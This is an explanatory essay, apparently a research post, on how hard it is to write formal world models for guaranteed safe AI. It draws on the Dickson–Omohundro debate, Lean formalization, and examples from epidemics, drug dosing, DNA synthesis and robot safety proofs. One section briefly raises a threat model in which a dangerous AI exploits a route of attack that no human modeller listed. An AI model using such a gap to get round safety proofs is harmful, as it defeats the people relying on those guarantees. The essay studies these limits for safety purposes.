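Automated abstraction refinement can also find the repair. The program starts with a coarse but sound abstraction, such as the three-state room with the transition from fine to hot allowed, and tries to prove the specification. When the proof fails, the program has a sequence of simple states that ends in a violation, and it checks whether that sequence is possible in the detailed model. If it is, the violation is a real fault in the system as modelled. If it isn't, perhaps because the radiator starts at 30 degrees, the program looks for a distinction that the abstraction has lost, adds it and tries again. The process may never finish if the detailed model has infinitely many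 states.

Now suppose the room has a large window, and sunlight adds half a degree every five minutes. With the heating off all day, the room settles at nearly 27 degrees. Neither model has a variable for sunlight. The simple model is still a sound abstraction of the detailed one, and the proof is still valid. Refinement cannot add sunlight, because the program takes new variables only from the detailed model. A thermometer in the room could show that the models are missing something, but someone would still have to work out that it was sunlight.

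This gap can be small for software, because the program's code can serve as the detailed model. A room or a railway has no such complete description, so someone has to decide what goes into the most detailed model.

### Rules for choosing variables

Some rules also help with that decision. One is dimensional analysis, which works because both sides of an equation must have the same units. Suppose a pendulum's period depends only on its length L, its mass, gravity g and the angle of its swing. The period must then be √(L/g) multiplied by some function of the angle, because no other combination gives a time, so we can rule out mass without doing an experiment.

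However, the rule does not give the function of the angle, and someone must first list the variables. If air resistance matters but the list omits it, the answer will look just as tidy. Engineers face a similar difficulty when they measure a ship's water resistance with a model at one-hundredth scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they cannot simply multiply the result by 100, because the relation is nonlinear. Finding that relation often takes a thorough study of the particular case.

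Separation of scales is another useful rule. A modeller can usually treat a variable as constant if it changes much more slowly than the quantities of interest, and assume it has already settled if it changes much faster. The temperature difference between the radiator and the air halves in about 15 minutes, so a model of a winter's heating bill can ignore it, but a model has to include it if a five-minute temperature rise could violate the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar argument to set aside quantum gravity, whose effects appear irrelevant to present AI systems. Such comparisons are easy once the modeller knows which processes to compare and roughly how fast or large they are.

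Sometimes a model's variables have to change. An early model treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of charged liquid. Physicists then realised they had to consider how protons and neutrons form shells to explain some of the nucleus's behaviour, so for this purpose they built a new model from the individual particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists commonly switch frameworks when the corrections to an old model become too complicated. A refinement program that started from the liquid drop could have described its shape and surface tension in ever finer detail without introducing individual protons.

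## Settled laws and open scientific questions

How much judgment a modeller needs depends partly on how much of the science is settled. Someone modelling a train can look up the laws of motion, but an unfamiliar virus may require new research before anyone can model it. In 2024, supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI argued over how much of the necessary science already exists.

### The dispute over complete rules

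Andrew Dickson began the exchange with an essay against the approach. He argued that formal verification deduces consequences from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his conclusion that any guarantee would concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

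Dickson's example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the design of its onboard software was free of bugs. They proved nothing about the descent through the atmosphere, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis he cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

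Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that the fundamental laws of everyday physics are complete. He relied on *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* (2015), in which the physicist Sean Carroll makes this case. Carroll's "Core Theory" consists of the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and most of the forces between them, and general relativity, which describes gravity. Carroll argues that dark matter and undiscovered particles make no difference to everyday life, and that any deeper theory, such as string theory, would affect it only through the Core Theory.

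Omohundro put the limit at energies of about 10¹¹ electron volts, the highest physicists had explored thoroughly with accelerators, and excluded gravity as strong as that near a black hole. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts, about one ten-billionth of the energy limit.

Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, complained that many people misunderstand how fundamental physics and experimental data combine in formal engineering models. He also argued that every engineering discipline has its own formal models and design rules, which experiments connect to the underlying physics. People cross some five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. For bridges, he proposed writing the engineers' rules in a formal language, so that "this design follows the rules" becomes a theorem that a computer can check.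 That would catch a design that breaks a rule but not a bad rule, and engineers learned the good rules largely from tests and experience.

Another participant objected that complete laws don't make complicated systems predictable, since even three bodies attracting one another can move chaotically. Omohundro answered that a proof need not trace a system's path. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys

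m × acceleration = −kx

where x is the distance from the resting point. It follows that the total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant. Since the first term cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). If the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is 2 joules, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever, and nobody has to simulate the motion. Leaving out friction is safe here because friction only removes energy. But a real spring obeys the equation only up to a certain stretch, and someone has to test the spring to find out where that is.

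### Freezing water

A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that anyone could check the claim about everyday physics. Nobody can calculate what the Core Theory implies for turbulence or for most manufacturing processes, so a conflict between theory and observation might go unnoticed. The sceptic compared this with Newton's theory of gravity, whose small errors could pass for noise until relativity explained them. However, astronomers had noticed a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it, which weakens the comparison.

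A defender of Omohundro's position, who had worked in molecular simulation, responded with the example of water's freezing point. Most of the Core Theory isn't needed for this problem. The weak force causes certain radioactive decays that don't matter for water, and gravity between molecules is negligible. The strong force holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists can use it to calculate the mass of a proton on a supercomputer, but an oxygen nucleus, with 16 protons and neutrons, is far beyond them, so they have to approximate. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light. The theory of these is so accurate that two very different ways of measuring one of its constants agree to about one part in a hundred million. The defender concluded that a computer with unlimited power would get the right freezing point from the known laws, with no adjustable numbers.

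The sceptic was more interested in what people can do without such a computer. Physicists use different approximations for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and often choose them by looking at how the material behaves. Someone who knew quantum field theory thoroughly but had never seen water freeze would not know that it forms a distinct type of ice, ice VII, under high pressure. Engineers also cope with effects they cannot model by making things much stronger than their calculations require.

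These positions are compatible. The defender said so, and probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. The sceptic's point matters more for someone writing a world model, because nobody has an unlimited computer.

One of the defender's examples supports this. A semiconductor's band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current. For decades, density functional theory was almost the only practical way to calculate it from first principles, and the calculated values were always too low. The defender saw this as evidence of honesty, since researchers had evidently not adjusted the method to get the answers they wanted. But researchers knew the values were too low only because they had measured real semiconductors.

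A useful model may also come mostly from data. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework paper's authors, describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation fitted to measurements. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was reportedly good enough for the robot to beat most people. But the approximation had no proven limit on its error. A safety proof would need such a limit, and fundamental physics doesn't readily provide one.

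### What scientists have written in Lean

Omohundro also pointed to scientists who are already formalizing their subjects in Lean, a proof assistant that lets people write definitions and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. In 2024 he said its main mathematical library contained most of an undergraduate curriculum and the beginnings of probability and physics.

His example from chemistry was work by the chemical engineer Tyler Josephson's group, which formalized textbook theories of how gases stick to surfaces. The oldest of these, published by Irving Langmuir in 1918, treats a surface as a set of identical sites, each holding at most one molecule. Let θ be the fraction of sites that are full and p the gas pressure. Molecules land on empty sites at a rate a·p·(1 − θ) and leave full ones at a rate d·θ, where a and d are constants. When the two rates balance,

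θ = Kp/(1 + Kp), where K = a/d

In Lean, every premise must be explicit, including conditions that a textbook may omit, such as that d is not zero. Using Lean led the group to add mathematical constraints missing from the published derivations. They also formalized Boyle's law and the equations of motion under constant acceleration.

Lean confirms that the formula follows from the premises. Laboratory experiments are needed to determine whether a particular catalyst has identical sites and whether molecules on neighbouring sites interact.

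PhysLean, a library that the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith started under the name HepLean, covers more of physics. By 2025 it included the quantum version of the weight on a spring and Wick's theorem, which particle physicists use to organise long calculations. Some of it comes from current research, such as theories with a second set of Higgs particles, but much of it is standard material. With libraries like these, a modeller doesn't have to derive known results again, but would still have to do most of the work of describing a hospital or a living cell.

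### A circuit

The balance between finished science and research varies greatly between subjects. At the easy end is a circuit that lets a car's computer monitor its battery. The computer's input tolerates at most 3.3 volts, so the designer puts two resistors, R₁ and R₂, in series across the battery and measures the voltage across the second:

V = battery voltage × R₂/(R₁ + R₂)

With a 12-volt battery and resistors of 30,000 and 10,000 ohms, V is 3.0 volts. If each resistor can differ from its label by 5 per cent, the worst combination gives 3.23 volts, which is still safe. The laws are over a century old and the manufacturer has measured the tolerances, so no research remains to be done.

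The designer can still get it wrong, because a car battery reaches about 14.4 volts while the engine charges it. Even with perfect resistors, V is then 3.6 volts. An experienced car electrician would know the charging voltage, and anyone else could measure it with a voltmeter.

### A drug in the body

Pharmacologists often assume that the body removes a constant fraction of a drug each hour. If a dose raises the concentration in the blood by c, and a fraction f of the drug remains when the next dose is due, then the peak concentration after many doses approaches

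c/(1 − f)

An imaginary drug is harmful above 8 milligrams per litre. Patients take it every six hours, each dose adds 2 milligrams per litre, and half of the drug present disappears between doses, so the peak settles at 4. In a patient whose kidneys work poorly, the drug may take 24 hours to fall by half. About 84 per cent is then left at the next dose, and the peak climbs to roughly 12.6 milligrams per litre.

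The formula is in textbooks, and a theorem prover could easily check it. The rates at which the body removes a drug come from measurements on volunteers and patients, including people with kidney disease. Much of this information exists for drugs that doctors have used for years.

For a new molecule, even a figure like 8 milligrams per litre is unknown. The molecule may bind to proteins its designers never considered, and finding out whether that harms anyone still requires research. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't provide. They would infer those facts from data, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Dickson complained that they left this problem in a footnote, when collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive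 part of modelling.

### An unfamiliar DNA sequence

DNA synthesis machines can make any sequence a customer orders, up to a limited length. The framework paper proposes proving that the risk of harmful applications stays below a cautious bound. Biologists know how cells translate DNA into proteins and have sequenced many dangerous viruses, but they cannot generally tell from an unfamiliar sequence what it will do to a person.

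Dickson used this example to show how much science is missing. A sequence might harm someone if it is the genome of a new virus, or if somebody inserts it into human cells. He argued that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, each far more complicated.

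The starting data would also be missing. In 2024, researchers at Google and their collaborators published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map contained 57,000 cells and took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only a few hundred of the cells for errors. One of the researchers said a map of an entire brain was unlikely in the next few decades.

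Omohundro agreed that nobody can yet determine automatically whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful. He wanted to prove something much simpler, that the machine would refuse to make any sequence that hadn't been approved through a government database or by an expert committee and then cryptographically signed. Tamper sensors would delete the machine's keys if someone opened it. This proof requires models of cryptography and electronics, which are far better developed than models of disease.

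This changes the specification from "harmless" to "approved". For a familiar sequence, the committee can rely on existing knowledge. For a new one, it must either refuse approval, which blocks some useful research, or make the scientific judgment that was left out of the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised a broader form of this worry in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that the framework moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people worked out directly which threats to worry about. But a signed list lets the machine's designer do without a theory of disease, and few sequences may need a difficult decision.

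### Does a dangerous AI imply a good model?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a reliably dangerous AI implies an accurate enough model, but that model might be a neural network that nobody can read, and a verifier needs one in a formal language. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that turning all of one's black-box knowledge into code might require at least AGI, in which case the method might come too late.

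A plan also needs less knowledge than a proof of safety. A burglar needs only one unlocked window, and if the first one he tries is locked, he can try another. Someone who wants to prove the house secure has to account for every way in. An AI could therefore be reliably dangerous without a model that covers everything it might do.

The argument also does not show that the modeller must be as capable as the dangerous AI. A modeller can list the possible routes of attack without knowing how to carry them out, and can assume for safety that every defence might fail. The model is inadequate if the AI knows a route that no one else has thought of. This is unlikely to matter for the battery circuit, but it could matter a great deal for DNA, where an AI might discover a biological mechanism that no human modeller had considered.

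Dickson thought that even AGI would not be enough to fill the gaps. Experts had already spent something like millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the necessary models, so he saw no reason to expect a breakthrough from more workers of the same ability. He expected major help only from artificial superintelligence, if at all.

This argument is persuasive where scientists lack experiments or ideas, but much less so where the knowledge exists and nobody has had time to formalize it, as in much of engineering. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The original toolkit determined what counted as correct, so the test is evidence that AI can supply skilled labour, but only weak evidence that it can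 settle open questions in biology. Even a superintelligence might be unable to settle those from existing data and have to wait for experiments.

### Checking consistency instead of correctness

In a reply to Omohundro, Jobst Heitzig wrote that since all models are wrong to some extent, it is unclear what a guarantee about a model actually guarantees. He was especially doubtful about assigning probabilities to human behaviour, which the framework would leave open, and to unique large-scale events.

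The question is hardest for the sciences that inform public policy. In her May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann names climate and weather, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy as an important area for formal modelling. She aims to make models in this area more formal, easier to combine and easier to audit, but does not propose to certify AI systems that act on their own. She writes that the work may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", because the evidence is of many kinds and the causal structure is uncertain.

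The thesis does not define correctness proofs or consistency checks. On a natural reading, a correctness proof shows that a system meets its specification in a model people trust, while a consistency check shows that a model's parts and assumptions do not contradict one another or the evidence.

The part of an epidemic model that describes how the disease spreads might assume that people are infectious for five days on average, while the part that predicts how many people must isolate assumes ten. A computer can find this contradiction if both parts are written in a common formal language. This would be valuable in a large model that several teams have built, since no one person may have read all of it.

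Setting the infectious period to either five or ten days would repair the model. In the standard equations for an epidemic, the rate at which an infected person infects others equals the growth rate, here 0.1 a day, plus the recovery rate. With five infectious days, this is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 new infections a day, or 1.5 over the whole illness. With ten days, it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 a day, or 2 in total. If nothing else changes, the first version predicts that about 58 per cent of the population will eventually catch the disease, and the second about 80 per cent. Both versions are consistent and match the early growth in cases, so someone has to find out how long patients remain infectious to choose between them.

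Climate models are closer to settled physics, since they start from the equations for moving air and for heat. But they divide the atmosphere into blocks larger than many clouds, so modellers represent those clouds with approximate formulas adjusted to observations. In economics, a computer can check that every loan in a model appears as somebody else's debt, but economists still disagree about whether households will spend more after a tax cut.

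## Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in an equation, such as a train's braking rate, when the modeller accepts the equation itself. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the equations, variables or causal links are right. Statisticians have standard procedures for estimating numbers, and software carries out most of the steps. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, observed that statisticians acknowledged structural uncertainty much less often than parametric uncertainty. They commonly searched the data for one best structure and then calculated as if they knew it to be correct, which tends to make the stated margins of error too narrow.

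### Estimating a number

Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents have antibodies to a new virus. It tests 400 random residents and 100 are positive, so the estimate is 25 per cent. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 2.2 percentage points. An interval of two standard errors on each side runs from about 21 to 29 per cent. With 40,000 tests, the margin on each side would shrink to less than half a percentage point.

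A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the modeller believes before seeing the data. If the prior treats every percentage as equally likely, the updated estimate is 101/402, again about 25 per cent. A modeller who trusts a survey from a neighbouring city might instead choose a prior equivalent to having already seen 10 positives in 100 tests, which gives an estimate of 110/500, or 22 per cent. Someone has to decide whether the neighbouring city is similar enough to justify that prior, although the decision would hardly matter with 40,000 tests instead of 400.

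More data do not always make an estimate more certain. Early case counts show how fast an epidemic is growing, but the same growth rate can fit an infectious period of five days or ten, as in the previous section's example. *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification* (Berger and Smith, 2018) describes a study of a car's suspension with nine unknown quantities. After seven test drives over two potholes, the estimates for seven of the nine had barely changed from their priors. The software still produces an estimate for each quantity, so someone has to notice which estimates mostly reflect the prior.

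Data from the wrong conditions can also mislead. Berger and Smith describe a computer model of pyroclastic flows, which are avalanches of hot gas and rock, at the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat. The flows were mostly silicon, so the modellers first used silicon's friction value. The model then gave very low ten-year risks for events that had happened often during that decade. Massive flows behave differently from ordinary silicon, so the modellers had to re-estimate the friction from flows whose volume and length they knew.

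### Fitting numbers to a wrong equation

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, uses a falling ball to show what happens when the equation itself is wrong. The ball starts at a height of 8 metres, moving downwards at 1 metre per second. Gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared, and air resistance slows it. The modeller's equation leaves out the air:

height = 8 − vt − gt²/2

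No values of the starting speed v and gravity g make this match the real ball at every moment.

Suppose the modeller measures the height perfectly after half a second and after one second. The equation fits both measurements if v is 1.8 and g is 5.4. The true values are 1 and 10, but the errors in the two estimates compensate for the missing air resistance. The fitted equation predicts that the ball will land after 1.42 seconds, but it lands after 1.52. Further measurements would narrow the margins around v and g, but the equation would still leave out air resistance.

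### One reproduction number, two thresholds

The choice of equations can matter a great deal in an epidemic. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune yet. If everyone mixes alike and a fraction h of the population is immune, each case infects R₀(1 − h) others. This falls to one when

h = 1 − 1/R₀

Above this level, the herd-immunity threshold, the disease declines even without restrictions. If R₀ is 2.5, the threshold is 60 per cent.

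Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, kept the same R₀ but let people differ in age and social activity. They used six age groups, with contact rates from a study of real social contacts, and three activity levels. In each age group, a quarter of the people had half the normal number of contacts and another quarter had twice as many as normal. They modeled an epidemic under restrictions and calculated how many people it had to infect to prevent a second wave once the restrictions ended.

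| Differences in the model | R₀ = 2.0 | R₀ = 2.5 | R₀ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Age | 46.0% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Activity | 37.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Age and activity | 34.6% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

Activity has the larger effect. Someone with twice the contacts is twice as likely to catch the virus and then infects twice as many people, so each group contributes to the spread in proportion to its size times the square of its activity. This gives 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625 for the least active group, 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 for the middle group and 0.25 × 2² = 1 for the most active. The most active quarter accounts for 64 per cent of the total, and the virus tends to reach these people first. When 26 per cent of the least active group, 45 per cent of the middle group and 70 per cent of the most active have been infected, that is only 46.3 per cent of the population. But the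 potential for spread has fallen to 40 per cent of its original level, so each case infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other person.

An R₀ of exactly 2.5 is compatible with thresholds of both 60 and 43 per cent, so a better estimate of R₀ would not show which is right. The modeller would need evidence about how much people differ. In *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) consider the effect of differences in susceptibility almost impossible to measure. Britton and colleagues called their own activity levels arbitrary and offered 43 per cent as an illustration. The 43 per cent figure also applies only to immunity from infection. If a fully effective vaccine is given to people at random, the threshold is 60 per cent in both models.

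Britton and colleagues added that nobody knew what would happen if people's activity changed over time. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, studied this. For one common pattern of variation, they derived a threshold of

h = 1 − R₀^(−1/λ)

where λ is 1 if everyone is alike and is larger if people differ more. From the first wave in New York, Chicago and several American states, they estimated λ at between four and five. With an R₀ of 2.5, this gives a threshold of only 17 to 20 per cent. But some of the differences were temporary, since a person who sees many friends one month may stay at home the next. The researchers estimated that lasting differences alone give a λ of about two, which raises the threshold to 37 per cent. A city could therefore pass the lower figure, see infections fall, and have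 another wave once people's habits changed. A modeller who fitted λ to the first wave and assumed fixed habits would have missed this.

### Averaging over several models

Draper's response to structural uncertainty is to keep several structures and weight their predictions. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the candidates, x is the data and y is the quantity to predict, then

p(y | x) = p(S₁ | x) p(y | x, S₁) + p(S₂ | x) p(y | x, S₂) + …

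Each term multiplies the probability of a structure, given the data, by what that structure predicts. Suppose a city lifts its restrictions once infection has made half the population immune. The uniform model predicts a second wave, and the model with a 43 per cent threshold predicts none. If the modeller gives the uniform model a probability of 0.3, the chance of a second wave is 30 per cent.

New data change these weights by a fixed rule, but a structure that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the data. A modeller cannot avoid this problem by giving every conceivable structure some probability. Draper points out that even for ten yes-or-no observations, the space of all possible models has more than 1,000 dimensions. The usual assumption, that the observations are independent and each has the same chance of a yes, reduces this to one dimension. Ten observations are far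 too few to choose among the models that this assumption excludes.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using neural networks to approximate this kind of averaging over machine-generated theories, and they expect the result to approach the correct Bayesian answer as computation grows. Automated equation discovery might also add candidate theories. But the correct Bayesian answer still depends on which theories started with nonzero probability.

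Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980, a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten leading models under twelve scenarios. Under the group's main scenario, the spread of the ten models implied a 1986 price between $27 and $51 a barrel. The actual price was about $13. Draper later averaged over all twelve scenarios and allowed for errors in each model's predictions. This made the range much wider, but still gave only a 1 per cent chance of a price below $14. He argued that this average would have encouraged investors to hedge more, and that all the necessary information was available in 1980. Even so, people had to think of the scenarios and decide how likely each one was.

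### Adding a term for the model's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, took a different approach that does not require a list of rival structures. They kept one model and added a term for its error:

reality = model with its best parameter values + discrepancy

The discrepancy is an unknown function of the conditions. Modellers usually describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. They choose one in which similar conditions tend to have similar errors. Measurements then narrow the range of plausible curves.

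For the falling ball, with the true values of v and g, the discrepancy is 18 centimetres after half a second and about 1.5 metres after one second. But a v of 1.8, a g of 5.4 and zero discrepancy at both times fit the two measurements equally well. The modeller needs outside knowledge, such as the strength of gravity, to tell a wrong number from a wrong equation. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites a finding by Tuo and Wu that the method can give unreasonable parameter estimates.

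The car-suspension team used a discrepancy term to predict the forces on a different vehicle without seeing its test results. The computer model alone was far off for the most serious impact, but the corrected prediction was accurate. It missed a smaller dip about two seconds later, because nothing similar had appeared in earlier drives or simulations. Berger and Smith warn that modellers cannot in general trust such a correction outside the range of the data behind it. This seriously limits its use in a safety proof, which may have to cover conditions too rare or dangerous to measure.

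### When nobody can give the odds

Both methods require probabilities, and sometimes nobody has good grounds for choosing them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Ammann wants her programme's modelling framework to handle it alongside Bayesian probability. One way is to use a set of probability distributions and require the specification to hold for all of them.

In the city example, a modeller might commit only to a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 for the uniform model. If half the population is immune, the chance of a second wave is then between 20 and 70 per cent, so nobody can certify that it is below 10 per cent. If 65 per cent are immune, neither model predicts a second wave, so the specification holds whatever the uniform model's probability. Modellers can also drop the probabilities and cover a set of possible behaviours, as the next section explains.

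But both epidemic models assume that infection leaves people immune for a long time. If immunity fades within months, a second wave could follow even at 65 per cent. Neither the average of the two models nor any distribution in the set gives this outcome any probability. A discrepancy curve fitted to the first few months would contain little evidence of it. Fading immunity is easy to add to a model once someone thinks of it. *Effective immunity and second waves* (2020) fitted a 25-parameter epidemic model repeatedly, with immunity lasting from one to 32 months. But it describes its inferences as "entirely conditional upon the model used".

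### Where ε comes from

Since any list of alternatives may be incomplete, Berger and Smith want modellers to state the probability of a "big surprise", in which the real system behaves in a way that no current model can capture. The ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, has a similar purpose, since it limits the chance that the model is wrong at any one step. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000,

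(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A system that makes one decision a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. To guarantee safety over that period with 99 per cent probability, ε has to be about one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not explain how to obtain ε, but a long record of correct predictions can sometimes provide an upper bound. If a model has made N predictions without an error, and errors are independent, a standard statistical rule puts ε below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that ε is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million correct predictions, or five weeks at one per second. A 99 per cent guarantee needs an error-free record about 300 times as long as the period it covers, so a one-year guarantee needs 300 years of predictions, or one year of predictions from 300 copies of the system.

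Such records exist for what Berger and Smith call "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters make similar predictions often and soon learn the results. Almost none exist for "climate-like" tasks, such as designing a new high-speed railway, where the decision is effectively made once.

Copies of a system may also share an error. Berger and Smith compare two ways of producing missiles. In one, each missile has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. In the other, the production process has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every missile fail. The chance that ten missiles all work is about 35 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. A missing variable in a world model is like the shared flaw. If it matters only in conditions that none of the 300 copies has met, their perfect record is poor evidence about it.

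In such cases, someone has to estimate ε by judgment. A more capable modeller, human or AI, may lower the true chance of error by thinking of alternatives that others missed, but still has to estimate how many remain. Even physicists have underestimated their errors when measuring a single constant. Draper notes that about every 20 years, they accepted a new value for the speed of light that was inconsistent with the previous margin of error. The margins allowed for random error but not for bias in the experiments.

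## Bounding outcomes instead of predicting them

Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring showed that a safety proof does not always need a prediction. The proof can use an over-approximation, which is a model that includes everything that might happen, even if it also includes things that never will. For example, nobody can say where a pedestrian will be in five seconds, but a modeller can easily work out how far she could sprint in that time. If the AI system is safe wherever she goes within that distance, the modeller does not need to know where she is heading.

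Outcomes are often much easier to bound than to predict, which is the strongest reason to think that writing a world model does not take frontier-level judgment.

### How to enclose every outcome

The simplest technique adds a bounded disturbance to a differential equation, as Platzer and Quesel did for wind and friction. Suppose a drone hovers over a point and flies back towards it faster the further it drifts. If x is its distance downwind in metres and w is the push of the wind in metres per second, then

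rate of change of x = −2x + w, where w is between −1 and 1

At half a metre from the point, the drone flies back at 1 metre per second, enough to cancel the strongest gust. So a drone that starts within half a metre of the point never leaves that range, however the wind changes. The modeller needs to know a limit on the gusts but doesn't have to forecast the wind.

A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time. If the drone starts exactly over the point, its reachable set after half a second extends 32 centimetres to each side, and this distance grows towards 50 centimetres over time. Most equations can't be solved exactly like this, so software advances in short steps and encloses the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, rounding outwards each time. If the boxes never touch an unsafe region, the system is safe. If one does, the system may be unsafe,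 or the box may include states the system can't reach. A vehicle can also run this calculation as it drives, but *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that the calculation must finish before the next control decision, typically within 10 to 100 milliseconds.

Probabilities can have bounds too. A Markov model lists a system's states and the probability of moving from each one to the next, and an interval version gives a range for each probability. Suppose a delivery robot's next state is one of these:

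| Next state | Probability of entering it | Chance of later hitting someone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% |
| Sensor failure | 0 to 0.1 | 10% |

To find the worst case, the verifier gives the most dangerous states as much probability as the ranges permit. This gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.2%. The verifier then uses this figure as the risk of the robot's present state and works backwards to the states before it. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this method, which extends dynamic programming, the standard method for such backward calculations. The extension in effect applies a set of probability distributions at every step.

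Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people nondeterministically, as in the loudspeaker example. Each person has a set of possible behaviours, some of which may be random.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot travels along a hospital corridor at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It therefore takes one second to stop and covers one metre. Meanwhile, somebody may be coming towards it. If v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate and V the highest speed at which anyone approaches, the robot needs a clearance of

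v²/(2b) + V × v/b

If people approach at no more than 2 metres per second, this is 1 + 2 = 3 metres. If they approach at no more than 10 metres per second, roughly the average speed of a world-record 100-metre sprint, it is 1 + 10 = 11 metres. Neither figure depends on why people walk where they do.

Suppose the corridor is 8 metres long and someone could step in at the far end. With the lower limit on people's speed, the robot can travel at full speed until it is 3 metres from the end. With the higher limit, it can never travel at full speed and has to start at no more than about 1.5 metres per second, then slow to about 0.6 by the time it is 3 metres from the end.

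But the lower limit is wrong whenever someone runs. If a child comes in at 4 metres per second when the robot is 3 metres away, they collide after about half a second, while the robot is still moving at 0.9 metres per second. The hospital has to choose between a slow robot and an assumption that people may break. Measuring how fast people move in the corridor would help, and would not require an exceptional scientist.

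### What the published proofs allow

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more complete version of this result. Their robot drives along curves, makes a decision at least every ε seconds and may accelerate at a rate A in between. Before it accelerates or chooses a new curve, it needs a clearance of more than

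v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

If V is zero, this is the formula that Platzer and Quesel found for a train that has to stop. If A is 2 metres per second squared and ε is a tenth of a second, the hospital robot's clearance rises from 3 metres to 3.8 for walkers and from 11 to 13.4 for sprinters.

The obstacles in the model may move in any direction, at any speed up to V. In one version, they may also change course any number of times between the robot's decisions. The model leaves open which obstacle the robot is checking, so the proof covers them all without the researchers having to list them.

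They did have to decide what safety means when others may drive into the robot on purpose. They settled mainly on "passive safety", which requires the robot to be stationary whenever a collision happens. The theorem prover completed 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically, but people supplied the crucial invariants, the conditions that stay true throughout the motion.

Mitsch and colleagues also calculated how fast a robot could travel under these rules. The figures below are for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared and decides every tenth of a second.

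| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Top speed if obstacles never move | Top speed if obstacles move at up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m, as in a corridor | 1.85 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| 0.25 m, as in a doorway | 0.63 m/s | 0 |

The robot cannot go through a doorway if it has to assume that the door frame, like any other obstacle, might move at 2 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues therefore verified another version in which each obstacle has its own speed limit, so the robot can treat the door frame as fixed and go through. This makes the robot more useful, but it relies on the sensors not mistaking a person for a door frame.

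### Narrower bounds and what they assume

Better mathematics can sometimes tighten a bound without adding assumptions about the world. Suppose a robot drives at 4 metres per second around a circle 2 metres in circumference. In one second it goes round twice but never gets more than 64 centimetres from where it started. The study's first models left out the curve and so bounded the robot's movement at the full 4 metres. Mitsch and colleagues then verified a condition based on the obstacle's distance from the circle.

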